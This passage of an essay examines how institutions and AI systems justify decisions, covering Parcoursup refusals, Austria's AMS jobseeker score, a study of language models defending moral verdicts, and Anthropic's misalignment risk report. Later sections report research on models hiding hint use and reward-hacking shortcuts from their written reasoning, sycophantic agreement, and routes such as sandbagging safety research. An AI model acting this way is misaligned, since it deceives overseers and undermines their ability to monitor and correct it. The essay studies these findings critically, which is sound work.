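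Tajouri and colleagues know that a justification can be insincere, and they want assent to come from reasoned deliberation. But they write that an expressive justification will fail if it appeals to values the designers didn't hold. If success means assent, such a justification will fail only if the recipient finds out that the designers didn't hold those values.

Perelman, one of the two thinkers they draw on, distinguished persuading a particular audience from convincing, which aims at the agreement of any reasonable person. Habermas, the other, separated discussion aimed at mutual understanding from speech that merely gets people to do what the speaker wants. One could turn these ideas into a test by asking whether Chloé would still accept the refusal if she knew how the committee had really decided and why the university had chosen to give her these reasons. Her acceptance of the false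 letter fails this test, though an honest letter might pass it even if it disappointed her.

To apply the test, someone has to compare the justification with a faithful explanation of the decision. This is a good reason to keep both columns of the table, though Tajouri and colleagues don't use one to check the other.

Applicants can also refuse to accept a decision when the reasons for it are good. If only one in ten applicants for law at Paris 1 were a good student, there would be 1,900 good students for 745 places, so no method of selection could give them all the course they wanted. Applicants also disagree about what merit is. The future notary thought her internships and career plan should have counted, while many families believe the best grades should win. Alice and Chloé could each sincerely say that she had more merit than the other.

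A university therefore can't be expected to convince everyone it rejects, but it could reasonably be asked to explain why it gives grades so much weight. A head of psychology quoted in *Contester Parcoursup* said that relying on grades was more practical than judging motivation and protected teaching staff better. That may well be why the department relies on grades, but an applicant has little cause to accept it as a justification. A better defence would be that grades predict who will cope with the course, if the department has evidence that they do.

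There are other objections that no university can answer. Courbon and Gumbs held an online consultation with 1,663 participants, who were not a representative sample. Of these, 56 per cent thought it wrong for Parcoursup to limit access to courses that are officially non-selective, while 37 per cent thought it legitimate because places are limited. People in the first group could accept that the teachers had ranked everyone impeccably and still object to the limit, and only the government can tell them why there aren't more places.

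### Can dialogue work for a million applicants?

Tajouri and colleagues conclude that the communicative model is the most promising, and they call for technical means of holding such discussions. They acknowledge that French universities are short of staff and money but don't discuss the problem further. At Paris 1, about 17,000 people applied for law and got no offer. A ten-minute conversation with each of them would take about 2,800 hours, or 81 weeks of full-time work for one person. If only 1,000 asked for a conversation, one person could hold them all in less than five weeks, which a large department might manage.

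But Allouch told Courbon and Gumbs that better-off families, who know how to deal with institutions, are the most likely to contest a result, so the people who asked would not be typical. A conversation would only make the university's explanation more polite unless it could change the decision, and then it would often give a second chance to applicants who already had the most help.

Discussing the ranking rule before the committee uses it would be fairer and take much less work. Teachers and pupils' representatives could argue once about whether motivation should count for 15 per cent, and the result would apply to all 19,000 applicants. Tools for contesting an algorithm's norms could help. Individual replies could then focus on mistakes, which applicants can prove more easily if the rule is public. Chloé might still reject the rule, but she would have had someone to argue for her before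 she lost a place because of it.

The government had that argument late and in a hurry. On 19 October 2026, during protests by pupils and students, it defended Parcoursup with figures for the year. *Beaucoup pestent contre Parcoursup dans la rue* (Boero, 2026) reports that a record 1,046,000 people had applied and that 91.5 per cent of the secondary school pupils among them had received an offer. The government also held what RTL's *Orientation, transparence, places à l'université* (2026) calls an "express" consultation. A week after publishing the figures, it announced that it would replace the platform (Ministère de l'Education nationale, *Remplacement de la plateforme Parcoursup, plafonnement du nombre d’élèves par classe*, 2026).

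By then the protests had lasted five weeks. They were also about class sizes, the state of school buildings and the shortage of university places, so the government's failure to justify individual refusals was at most one cause. According to Yaktu's *Parcoursup évoluera en 2027 avant d’être remplacé en 2028* (2026), the government promised clearer selection criteria and clearer refusals for 2027, a new system in 2028 and 15,000 more places in higher education. Clearer refusals would tell someone like Chloé more about why she was refused. The extra places might have got her in, but they equal only about 1.4 per cent of the number of applicants. 24matins' *Parcoursup promis à la sortie, mais la colère lycéenne demeure* (2026) reports that unions called the measures insufficient and kept up the protests.

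## A score for jobseekers: designing justifications that can be challenged

French applicants can ask why a course turned them down, but they have no regular way to dispute the rule it used. Kolarova and Schmude want institutions to design justifications that invite such challenges. They illustrate the idea with a score that Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), planned to give jobseekers.

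Bachberger-Strolz's *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz* dates the plan to about 2015. Unemployment was rising, the budget for helping people back to work was not keeping pace, and officials were debating how to spend it more selectively. The AMS began developing the score in 2016 and meant to make it compulsory for its counsellors from January 2021.

The system predicted a person's chances of finding work from ten characteristics: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation, previous career, the local labour market and how long the person's case had been open. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, lists them in its judgment *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). The system then put each person in one of three groups. It ignored motivation, addiction, debt and housing, so counsellors had to consider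 these themselves.

| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Over 66% for at least 90 days' work within seven months | Quick placement in a job |
| Medium | Everyone else | Intensive support of every kind |
| Low | Under 25% for at least 180 days' work within two years | Most measures, but no expensive specialist training |

PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the low group would have had access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures. The rest included the courses most likely to lead to a new trade.

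### Points off for women

A research firm, Synthesis Forschung, built the model by looking for the characteristics that best predicted employment in past records, as AlgorithmWatch's *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* describes. In 2018 the firm published one version of the formula, for the seven-month prediction. It adds up points for a person's characteristics and converts the total, x, into a probability:

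chance of work = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A total of zero gives a 50 per cent chance. Being a woman takes 0.14 off the total, and caring duties take off another 0.15, but only for women. Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled* points out that disabled people and people over 30 also lose points.

These deductions are small, but they matter to anyone near the edge of a group. Suppose one man has a total of 0.70 and another has a total of −1.00, and that the two-year formula makes the same deductions as the published one. Women with the same records would get these results:

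| | Man | Woman | Woman with caring duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good record, chance within seven months | 67% (high) | 64% (medium) | 60% (medium) |
| Poor record, chance within two years | 27% (medium) | 24% (low) | 22% (low) |

The deduction would help a woman with a good record, because it would move her into the group that gets the most support, but it would hurt a woman with a poor record. For example, a hypothetical mother of two, Marta, with a poor record and a predicted chance of 22 per cent, could not go on an expensive course that would be open to a father with the same record.

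The developers defended treating mothers and fathers differently by saying that, statistically, caring duties did not reduce men's chances of work. On this view, the deductions only reflect how the labour market treats women, and removing them would make the model less accurate. The AMS told the newspaper Jungle World that the model was right 85 per cent of the time, more often than any other used by an employment service in the EU. But the AMS also told the digital rights group epicenter.works that it registers over a million people a year. If it scored a million of them at that accuracy, about 150,000 scores would be wrong.

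Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, defended the three groups as efficient because the service would not waste resources on people who would not benefit. This is a justification in the full sense, since it appeals to a purpose that taxpayers and many jobseekers share. But the score does not support it, because the model predicted only how likely people were to find work, and the benefit of a course is the difference between a person's chances with it and without it. If a course would raise one person's chances from 50 to 60 per cent and Marta's from 22 to 37 per cent, it would help Marta more, although her score is lower.

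Marta could also object even if the predictions were better. If her chances are poor partly because employers avoid hiring mothers, she can argue that this is a reason to give her more help.

### Who stopped the score?

Austria's data protection authority stopped the plan in 2020, as the Verwaltungsgerichtshof records and a minister confirmed in an answer to the Austrian Parliament. Kolarova and Schmude write that an Austrian court stopped it, but the courts became involved only afterwards.

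| Date | Body | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2020 | Data protection authority | Bans the system from January 2021 unless it has a proper legal basis by then |
| 18 December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifts the ban |
| 21 December 2023 | Verwaltungsgerichtshof | Sets aside that judgment |
| 1 September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Rules for the AMS again |

The authority mainly objected that the law on the AMS did not clearly authorise this kind of profiling, and that some counsellors, with less time for each interview, would simply adopt the score. It thought this would in practice lead to automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 of the GDPR restricts.

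The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected the first objection, finding that the law described the AMS's tasks clearly enough. But after the SCHUFA judgment on scores that people rely on heavily, the Federal Administrative Court had to re-examine how counsellors would use the AMS score. It concluded that their role was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". They had to interview each jobseeker first, they could correct the result, and the system could not reverse their corrections. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

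The AMS gained little from winning. It had already deleted the system and its data in autumn 2020, losing almost all of the roughly 2.5 million euros it had invested, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Kopf said the AMS would not revive the system, and complained that critics had prejudged it and undermined trust in institutions.

Kopf could fairly say that the courts had found the system lawful under data protection law, but no court had to decide whether people with middling chances of finding work should get the most help. A jobseeker who objected to that policy would have learned from five years of litigation only that the AMS was allowed to process her data and that a counsellor would have made the final decision on her group.

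### What would jobseekers ask?

In *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues studied what people who might be subject to such a system want to know. They recruited 24 people from a job agency and an apartment complex with mostly retired residents, and interviewed them in German. Each participant considered either an algorithm for predicting employment or a health wristband for the care of older people, and had to decide whether an institution should adopt it.

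For the first 15 minutes, the participants could ask whatever they liked, and a researcher answered aloud. For a second 15 minutes, they could also consult a list of typical questions that earlier researchers had compiled from expert users. This order let the researchers see what people wanted to know before they saw any suggestions. The questions were about the data, the system's technical specifications, how people would use it and the wider context.

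Participants who thought a system was risky asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. If Marta, the person with the most to lose, asks why she is in the low group, one answer is that the formula took 0.29 off her total. Another is that the system sorts people by their chances of finding work. A third is that the AMS wanted to spend less on people it thought it could not help, and only this answer gives her a purpose to argue with.

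The answers made participants more confident, but some still had trouble finding the information they needed or judging how well they had understood it. Others tried to rely on someone else to understand it for them. Greater confidence is therefore weak evidence that an explanation worked. The study was also small, and its participants were deciding whether to adopt a system, as a citizen might. Somebody who has just lost a training place may have different questions, such as how to get it back.

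### Two designs for the AMS

Kolarova and Schmude took two questions from this research and drafted an answer to each for the AMS score. They use "justification" to mean an account of the norms and values that guide a system's use, which excludes texts that merely rationalise a single output.

They propose that justifications should have four properties. A normative justification explains the values and intentions behind a system rather than its mechanics. An argumative one includes the views of different people with a stake in the system. A challengeable one gives its reasons in a way that invites opposition, without presenting them as settled fact. A relational one suits the relationship between the institution and the person it is addressing, so the AMS would not send a jobseeker the document it wrote for its auditors.

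The first design answers whether misclassification can harm people and gives points on both sides. For the AMS, the reassuring points could include the counsellor's power to correct the score, and the worrying ones could include lost courses and the risk that a busy counsellor will not correct anything. Marta would learn how a mistake could harm her and whom to ask about it.

The second design lists the ethical principles that the institution says guided the system's development. Kolarova and Schmude think both designs have all four properties, but this one seems weaker because it gives only the institution's view, and few people would oppose the principles themselves. Marta could use the list only if she also knew whether the AMS had followed it. Kolarova and Schmude suggest adding a second sheet with that information, which would probably be more useful than the first.

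They recognise that an institution could use a pleasing justification to hide a discriminatory system, and that people more readily believe reasons that confirm what they already think. They therefore want justifications to accompany explanations of how a system works. Having both helps people challenge a justification. If the AMS had promised equal treatment of women and men, anyone could have compared that promise with the −0.14 in the published formula and asked what the figure meant.

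Kolarova and Schmude also expect justifications to help people decide whether to accept or contest a decision. There is good evidence that people want justifications. In two experiments with 200 participants each, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, found that people expected both humans and AI systems to justify their bail decisions. But Kolarova and Schmude's is a position paper and does not test the designs. They leave open which information best helps people contest a decision and how to measure success.

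Suppose 100 jobseekers would appeal if the AMS told them only how the score worked, and 30 of them have a good case. A justification that cut the number of appeals to 50 might seem to have made the system more acceptable. It would have worked well if all 30 people with a good case still appealed, but badly if only ten of them did. Asking participants in an experiment how fair the decision felt would not distinguish between these results.

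### Answering a challenge with evidence

The computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer have worked on what happens after a person objects. In their account, an explanation can describe the system alone, but a justification must refer to a norm independent of the system and give evidence that the norm applies to the case. By this definition, the AMS could not justify placing Marta in the low group by citing her score, because she disputes the score.

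Henin and Le Métayer built a prototype called Algocate and applied it to credit decisions. When a person challenges a result, the reply must be based on a norm and on evidence about the case.

Suppose Marta challenges her score in this way because she has a new certificate in bookkeeping. The AMS system recorded education on a scale of only three levels, so it took no account of the certificate. The relevant norm is the rule that people belong in the low group if their chance of 180 days' work within two years is below 25 per cent. The AMS could look up 200 earlier jobseekers who resembled Marta and had a similar certificate. If 70 of them found that much work, their rate was 35 per cent, and Marta belongs in the medium group. If only 40 did, the rate was 20 per cent, and the AMS has justified her classification by its own norm. (With records of only ten such people, neither side could prove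 much.)

This improves on a list of factors, because Marta supplies a reason and the AMS has to answer it with evidence. It also lets her win without understanding the formula. But the evidence cannot settle the dispute if she accepts that her chances are poor and argues that people with poor chances should get the best training. She is then objecting to the policy itself, and the 200 records show what happened to jobseekers under the old policy.

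According to Kolarova and Schmude, Henin and Le Métayer also propose letting people contest the norms, so that the system reflects the values of the people affected as well as those of the institution. A tool could collect these objections and show which norm each one concerned, but somebody would still have to decide which should prevail.

### Letting people set the weights

In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried to settle the norms beforehand with a food charity in Pittsburgh that had to decide where to send donations. The people involved, including donors, volunteers and the organisations that received the food, chose how much weight to give to factors such as travel time, local incomes and access to food. The system turned each person's choices into a small model that ranked the possible recipients, then combined the rankings as votes.

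The voting method, the Borda count, gives points for each place in a ranking. With three possible recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none.

| | North | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer, who wants short journeys | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisation, which puts poverty first | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Member of staff, who weighs both | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 |

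In this invented example, East gets the food. The volunteer preferred North, but she can see how her view counted and why it lost. Kolarova and Schmude report that taking part made people more willing to accept decisions, even when the food went elsewhere.

The result still depends on how many votes each group has. If the recipient organisation's vote counted three times, West would win by seven points to six. No formula can determine how many votes it should have, so participation moves part of the dispute to an earlier stage. This is still an improvement, because people can argue about the votes before they know which donation they will lose.

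The method would be harder to apply to the AMS. A food charity makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, so an organisation that loses one donation may get the next, but Marta may have only one chance to retrain. If all jobseekers voted on who should get the expensive courses, those in the high and medium groups could outvote her, and taxpayers would have a claim to vote too. The people with the poorest prospects would need some guaranteed weight in the vote, or a rule protecting them that no vote could remove.

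### Who can accept the challenge?

The AMS had planned for some disagreement. Counsellors were to discuss the score with each jobseeker and record her view if she saw her chances differently. Each office had an ombudsman for complaints and a member of staff who could check whether a score was plausible. PPC Land reports that counsellors also received a detailed explanation of each classification. How much these arrangements would have helped Marta depends on what she wanted to dispute.

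| Marta's objection | Who could act on it |
|---|---|
| "I no longer have caring duties." | Her counsellor, by correcting the record |
| "My certificate improves my chances." | Her counsellor, by changing her group |
| "Being a woman should not lower my score." | The management of the AMS, by changing the model |
| "People with poor chances need the best courses." | The management of the AMS and the government, by changing the policy |

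The counsellor could settle the first two objections, which are about how the standard was applied. If she sympathised with either of the others, she could at most move Marta to the medium group as a favour, and the next woman with the same score would have to ask for the same favour.

The new designs would make all four objections easier to express, but they mostly help people hold an institution to its existing standard. Kolarova and Schmude give the example of an organisation that claims to use a race-neutral algorithm. If a decision looks racially biased, the person affected should be able to trigger a review, relying on the organisation's own principle. Somebody who rejects the principle needs a forum that can change it, which a better leaflet or a better search through past records doesn't provide.

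An employment service could create a procedure for challenging its policy from records it already had. The AMS would have held thousands of recorded disagreements. Each year it could have sorted them by subject, published the numbers and required its management to answer the most common objections to the policy. If a thousand mothers had disputed the deduction for caring duties, management would have had to defend it to all of them or drop it. The women would not have needed to organise a protest like the one over England's exam grades. The procedure would also fit Kolarova and Schmude's view that institutions, not the people they govern, should be responsible for checking that decisions are legitimate. They compare the alternative to cookie banners, which give people a right but make it so much trouble to use that most people just dismiss the banner.

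Kopf remarked after the 2025 ruling that an employment service today would probably use AI instead of the old regression. The regression at least contained a specific number that Marta could challenge. A more complex model could treat mothers just as badly without containing such a number, and she would then depend on someone else to find out what to challenge.

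## Language models asked to defend their moral verdicts

Marta could question only the people behind the AMS formula. Someone who gets a verdict from a language model can also question the model, which will produce a justification within seconds. That justification may be weak, or it may be strong but have little to do with how the model reached its verdict.

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) studied how well language models justify their moral verdicts. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, questioned each model about its verdict and had two models score the replies. The scores did not cover the verdicts themselves, so a model that argued from consequences and one that argued from strict duties could both score well.

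The study responds to a worry that Julia Haas and colleagues raised in *Nature* in 2026. They warned that a model might give acceptable moral answers by imitating how people write about morality, without relying on the considerations that make those answers acceptable. They recommended testing models with hostile questions, reasoning that a model that is only imitating should be unable to defend the individual steps of its argument when someone challenges them.

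### One dilemma in four phases

The dilemmas came from a collection called MoralChoice. In an invented example of the same general kind, Leo is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice this month. He made his care worker, Irene, promise not to tell his daughter, because he is afraid she would move him into a home. His daughter now phones Irene and asks how he is. What should Irene do?

In phase one, the model gives its verdict in its own words. It writes two texts, its reasoning before the verdict and a justification for the reader. Suppose that in its reasoning the model weighs Leo's safety against his independence and Irene's promise, and concludes that Irene should tell his daughter because safety matters most. In the justification, it writes that Leo could fall again and lie on the floor for hours.

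In phase two, a judge model identifies the type of argument in each text. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued common types, along with the critical questions that can defeat each one. Henselmans and colleagues chose 13 that suit moral deliberation and kept about 45 others in reserve. The judge then rewrites the standard critical questions to fit the dilemma.

| Text | Type of argument | Critical questions |
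|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | From a value and a goal to an action | Does keeping Leo safe conflict with his independence? Could Irene keep him safe without breaking her promise? |
| Justification | From consequences | How likely is another bad fall? What harm could telling his daughter do? |

In phase three, the model answers both sets of questions separately. Asked whether Irene could keep her promise, it might reply that an alarm would bring help after a fall but wouldn't prevent one.

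In phase four, two judge models score each answer on three tests from the philosopher Trudy Govier. The answer's claims must be acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient grounds for it. "People of Leo's age often fall" is acceptable and relevant, but it is not sufficient grounds for breaking a promise if a cheap alarm would be enough. "His daughter loves him" may be acceptable, but it is not relevant to how likely he is to fall.

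The judges mark each test as not met (0), partly met (0.5) or fully met (1). They also apply the tests to the defence as a whole. A single 0 anywhere makes the whole defence fail. If a model answered two questions and scored five 1s and one 0, its answers would average 0.83, but the defence would still fail.

### How the nine models did

Two judges each scored the study's 3,389 defences, giving 6,778 scores in total. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

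| Model | Average score | Defences that failed | Same type of argument in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | Unknown |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
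| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

When questioned about these dilemmas, the models rarely contradicted outright or abandoned their original arguments (2.1 per cent). Their answers were almost always relevant, and when a defence failed, it was usually because the model gave insufficient grounds or did not fully address the questions. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but used words such as "might" and "perhaps" about one and a half times as often.

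Hedging is sometimes the right response to a good question, though. Suppose the question about the alarm leads the model to say that Irene should tell Leo's daughter only if he refuses to wear one. That is probably a better verdict than the original, but the defence could lose marks because the model has narrowed its claim. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish a sensible concession from an evasive one, so the failure rates are a poor way to rank models' moral judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest failure rate, may have been evasive or more willing to accept a good objection.

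The judges agreed in 89.6 per cent of cases on whether a defence had failed, and a person reviewed the other 352. Much of this agreement could have arisen by chance because most defences passed. Two judges who each failed 18 per cent of defences at random, roughly the overall failure rate, would agree about 70 per cent of the time.

Both judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the models being judged. There is little sign of favouritism, since GPT-5.4 judged Claude's defences insufficient about as often as Claude did. But two language models could both rate confident prose more highly than a philosopher, or Leo, would. Llama's failure rate is also partly an artefact, because the model often didn't follow the required format, so the judges scored a mix of its reasoning and its answer.

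### The reasoning and the justification

Henselmans and colleagues found that models' reasoning was slightly easier to defend than the text they then wrote for readers, in the eight models whose reasoning could be scored. Across 3,182 paired comparisons, the advantage was at most 0.037 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the individual answers did not differ significantly in relevance.

The comparison wasn't quite fair, because a model had both texts when it defended its reasoning but only the justification when it defended its justification. The reasoning was also usually longer, often several times as long, which gave the judges more material to accept as grounds. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's reasoning also did better, even though there was only a summary of it to use, which was shorter than the justification. The researchers have not yet tested how much having both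 texts mattered.

The reasoning and the justification also used different types of argument on at least 20 per cent of dilemmas for every model, and on 42 per cent for Llama. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning but 16 per cent of the justifications. Claude classified all the arguments, so some of the differences may come from inconsistent labelling, but random mistakes would be unlikely to double the share of one type in the justifications alone. Henselmans and colleagues think that models recast their reasoning to make it easier to defend briefly. A reader who saw only the justifications would probably overestimate how much the models had relied on consequences.

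If Leo read the justification, he might respond by showing that he is unlikely to fall again. Even if he succeeded, he would not have addressed the reasoning, which ranked his safety above his independence.

### Did the stated reasons produce the verdict?

Matching the two texts would not help Leo if neither faithfully explained the verdict. Suppose a neighbour describes the dilemma to the model and says she thinks Irene should tell. The model agrees with her because models tend to agree with their users, but its reasoning and its justification mention only safety. It could answer every critical question well, and nothing in the four phases would reveal the neighbour's influence. An experimenter could easily detect that influence by deleting her opinion and checking whether the verdict changed.

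In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues planted biases in the questions they gave language models, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the right answer was always option A. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, and their step-by-step explanations hardly ever mentioned it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that models built to write out their reasoning used hints that researchers had slipped into the questions, but usually didn't mention them.

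Training can make the problem worse. Developers often reward a model for solutions that pass an automatic check, and the model may learn to pass by a shortcut, such as writing a program that prints the expected result without calculating it. Developers can penalise these shortcuts, but Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that in one training run at Google, the model's written reasoning was accidentally penalised too.

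According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the 26 per cent is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 80 of them, down from 89, and left out 46, up from 11. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

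The run was small and was not part of training any model that Google released. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, the effect may not always occur. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier evidence as inconsistent, with written reasoning becoming a worse guide to a model's behaviour in some studies. Google's stated policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

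The same thing could presumably happen with moral reasoning. If a company penalised its model for writing "the user seems to want a yes", the model might stop writing such remarks but keep giving users the answer they seem to want. Its written reasoning would then contain only respectable considerations, and might score better in the test of defences for that reason. Cheng also points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to have unusually strong control over what its written reasoning contains. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the relevant benchmark did not exist.

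People outside the companies can't always read a model's reasoning. Henselmans and colleagues received GPT-5.4's reasoning in encrypted form, so they could score only its justifications. For Claude and Gemini, they had summaries generated by the companies' systems, and other researchers have found that such summaries can misreport the reasoning. An outside auditor may therefore have only the justification to assess, which in this study was the weaker of the two texts.

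Babic, Cohen and Savulescu could reply that Irene needs a good argument, not the model's history. But as with the kidney queue, a good defence of one decision is little reason to trust the next. A model that follows its users' hints could defend the opposite conclusion just as well when somebody else asks. Libert and his colleagues report in another 2026 paper that the same models fail tests of coherence when they make moral decisions as agents, so a model that defends its verdicts well may still reach them inconsistently.

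### Principles that the people affected could accept

A defence can also be coherent, relevant and faithful but depend on a value that Leo rejects. Like the refused loan applicant, he may think the risk was his to take. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right goals and values, want to deal with such disagreements earlier, when people choose the principles a model will follow.

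Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to discover which moral principles are true. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this idea in *A Matter of Principle?* and argue that two common aims for AI, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when a system affects several parties. Irene's intentions, for example, don't determine what the model owes Leo, and a model that aims to be harmless still has to judge whether losing his home is a worse harm than a fall.

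Gabriel and Keeling also think that the usual defences of these aims are of the wrong kind, because they ignore the need to justify a system's conduct to the people it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes. They think these principles can meet a standard of public justification, much as laws are supposed to through public reason, and can vary between settings. A model that advises care workers might then follow different principles about confidentiality from one that advises banks.

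Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, similarly want norms that people could agree on despite their different values. If people haven't agreed on any, one option is to use the norms they would agree on. Where a system has little effect on anyone but its user, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think failing to agree does little harm, because people lose only the gains of cooperating. This reasoning would apply to a model helping Leo choose a novel, but not to one advising Irene about his secret.

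Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, ask how a model could find such an agreement with limited time and computing power. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate, which here means Leo, his daughter and Irene. When this isn't practical, the model could simulate their negotiation or apply a rule from earlier negotiations, such as "keep a client's confidence unless his life is in danger". Applying a rule takes little time or computing power, but the rule may fit a new case badly, so the model should choose its method according to the stakes and the resources each method needs.

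### Asking Leo or imagining him

One formula that Levine and colleagues suggest measures how good an agreement is by multiplying each person's gain from it, compared with having no agreement. The product is low if anyone gains very little. Here are invented gains for Leo and his daughter, leaving Irene out for simplicity.

| Option | Leo's gain | Daughter's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene tells his daughter | 1 | 8 | 8 |
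| Irene keeps quiet | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Leo wears an alarm and Irene keeps quiet | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The alarm scores much higher. But suppose the model wrongly assumes that Leo, like many people his age, worries more about falling than about moving. It might put his gain from the first option at 6 instead of 1. The product would then be 6 × 8 = 48, and the advice would be for Irene to tell his daughter instead.

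The model could ask Leo, and Levine and colleagues' approach gives a way to work out when this is worthwhile. The value of a method of deciding is its expected product minus a penalty for the trouble of using it. If the model thinks the two versions of Leo are equally likely, telling his daughter has an expected product of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 48 = 28, slightly more than the alarm's 25. If it asks first, it can choose the alarm for one version and telling his daughter for the other, which raises the expected product to 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 48 = 36.5. Asking is worthwhile if its penalty is smaller than this gain of 8.5.

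But if the model is 90 per cent sure that Leo worries more about falling, then by the same sum asking would add only 1.7. That is less than the 2 that asking takes away, so the model wouldn't ask. A model that is confidently wrong about people would therefore be the least likely to consult them.

The formula also takes as given what happens without an agreement. If Leo has nobody but Irene to look after him, almost any arrangement counts as a gain for him, including one he finds humiliating. This is an old objection to theories that base morality on mutual advantage, and Levine and colleagues accept that other standards are possible, including Scanlon's test of what people could reasonably reject. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a version that centres on impartial deliberation. This would probably treat Leo better, because an impartial person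 would not hold his weak position against him. The model would still have to know what mattered to him.

Simulated objections are still useful. Irene is on the phone and needs an answer soon, and a model that simulates Leo's reply may take the alarm into account before she breaks her promise. A company can also run thousands of simulated complaints against a proposed rule before it harms anyone. But Henselmans and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Flechtner in which language models' simulations of debate on contested ethical questions still fell short of standards for deliberation and representation. A company could check its simulations by comparing the objections its model predicts with those that real people make.

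Even an accurate simulation of the people affected could not do everything they can. Henselmans and colleagues contrast a "soft" version of Habermas's programme, in which the model anticipates what those people would say, with the "hard" version he favoured, in which they take part themselves. The real Leo could tell Irene that he had ordered an alarm yesterday. He could also release her from her promise, which no simulated Leo can do. Similarly, although a model can simulate an applicant's objection to a bank's threshold, only a real applicant can lodge an appeal that the bank has to answer.

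Levine and colleagues think negotiation between real people still matters, most of all in new situations that involve several parties and call for a definite agreement. They mention citizens' assemblies as a way to organise it. A sensible division of labour would use simulation to prepare a decision and find out whom to consult. Once Leo has objected, the model's prediction of what he would accept is no longer a good enough answer to him.

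In a conversation with the model, the real Leo might still give in to a bad argument. In another 2026 study that Henselmans and colleagues cite, leading AI systems persuaded people more effectively than expert human debaters did. The model might also give in to Leo just to please him. Henselmans and colleagues want new tests in which the people affected can accept or reject a model's concessions, with credit for a justified concession and a penalty for a flattering one.

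Experimenters could test whether a model is responding to reasons or to pressure by having Leo mention the alarm in one version of the conversation and merely repeat himself more angrily in another. A model that changed its verdict only in the first version would seem to be responding to reasons. But the experimenters would have to read the second conversation carefully, because Leo may be repeating a good objection that the model never answered.

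## An AI company's risk report and the reviewers who judged it

Leo wants to know whether a model gave Irene good advice about one phone call. People who oversee an AI company have to judge whether it should be using its model at all, and for what. They need a system-level justification, and the company holds most of the evidence for it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a justification, its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August 2026. The report covers the models the company had on 15 July, including one it used only internally. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means a model acting on aims that its developers did not intend, was low. The company had called this risk "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

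In October, three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

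### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic is concerned that a model with extensive access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in ways that make serious harm more likely later. For example, a model might alter the results of safety research. The company lists eight routes to catastrophe, ranging from models quietly holding back effort on safety research to models undermining decisions in major governments.

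It then divides misalignment into kinds. Some is known, because Anthropic has seen it. Unknown misalignment might be pervasive, affecting a model's behaviour in most situations, or might appear only in particular contexts. In outline, the risk from each kind is

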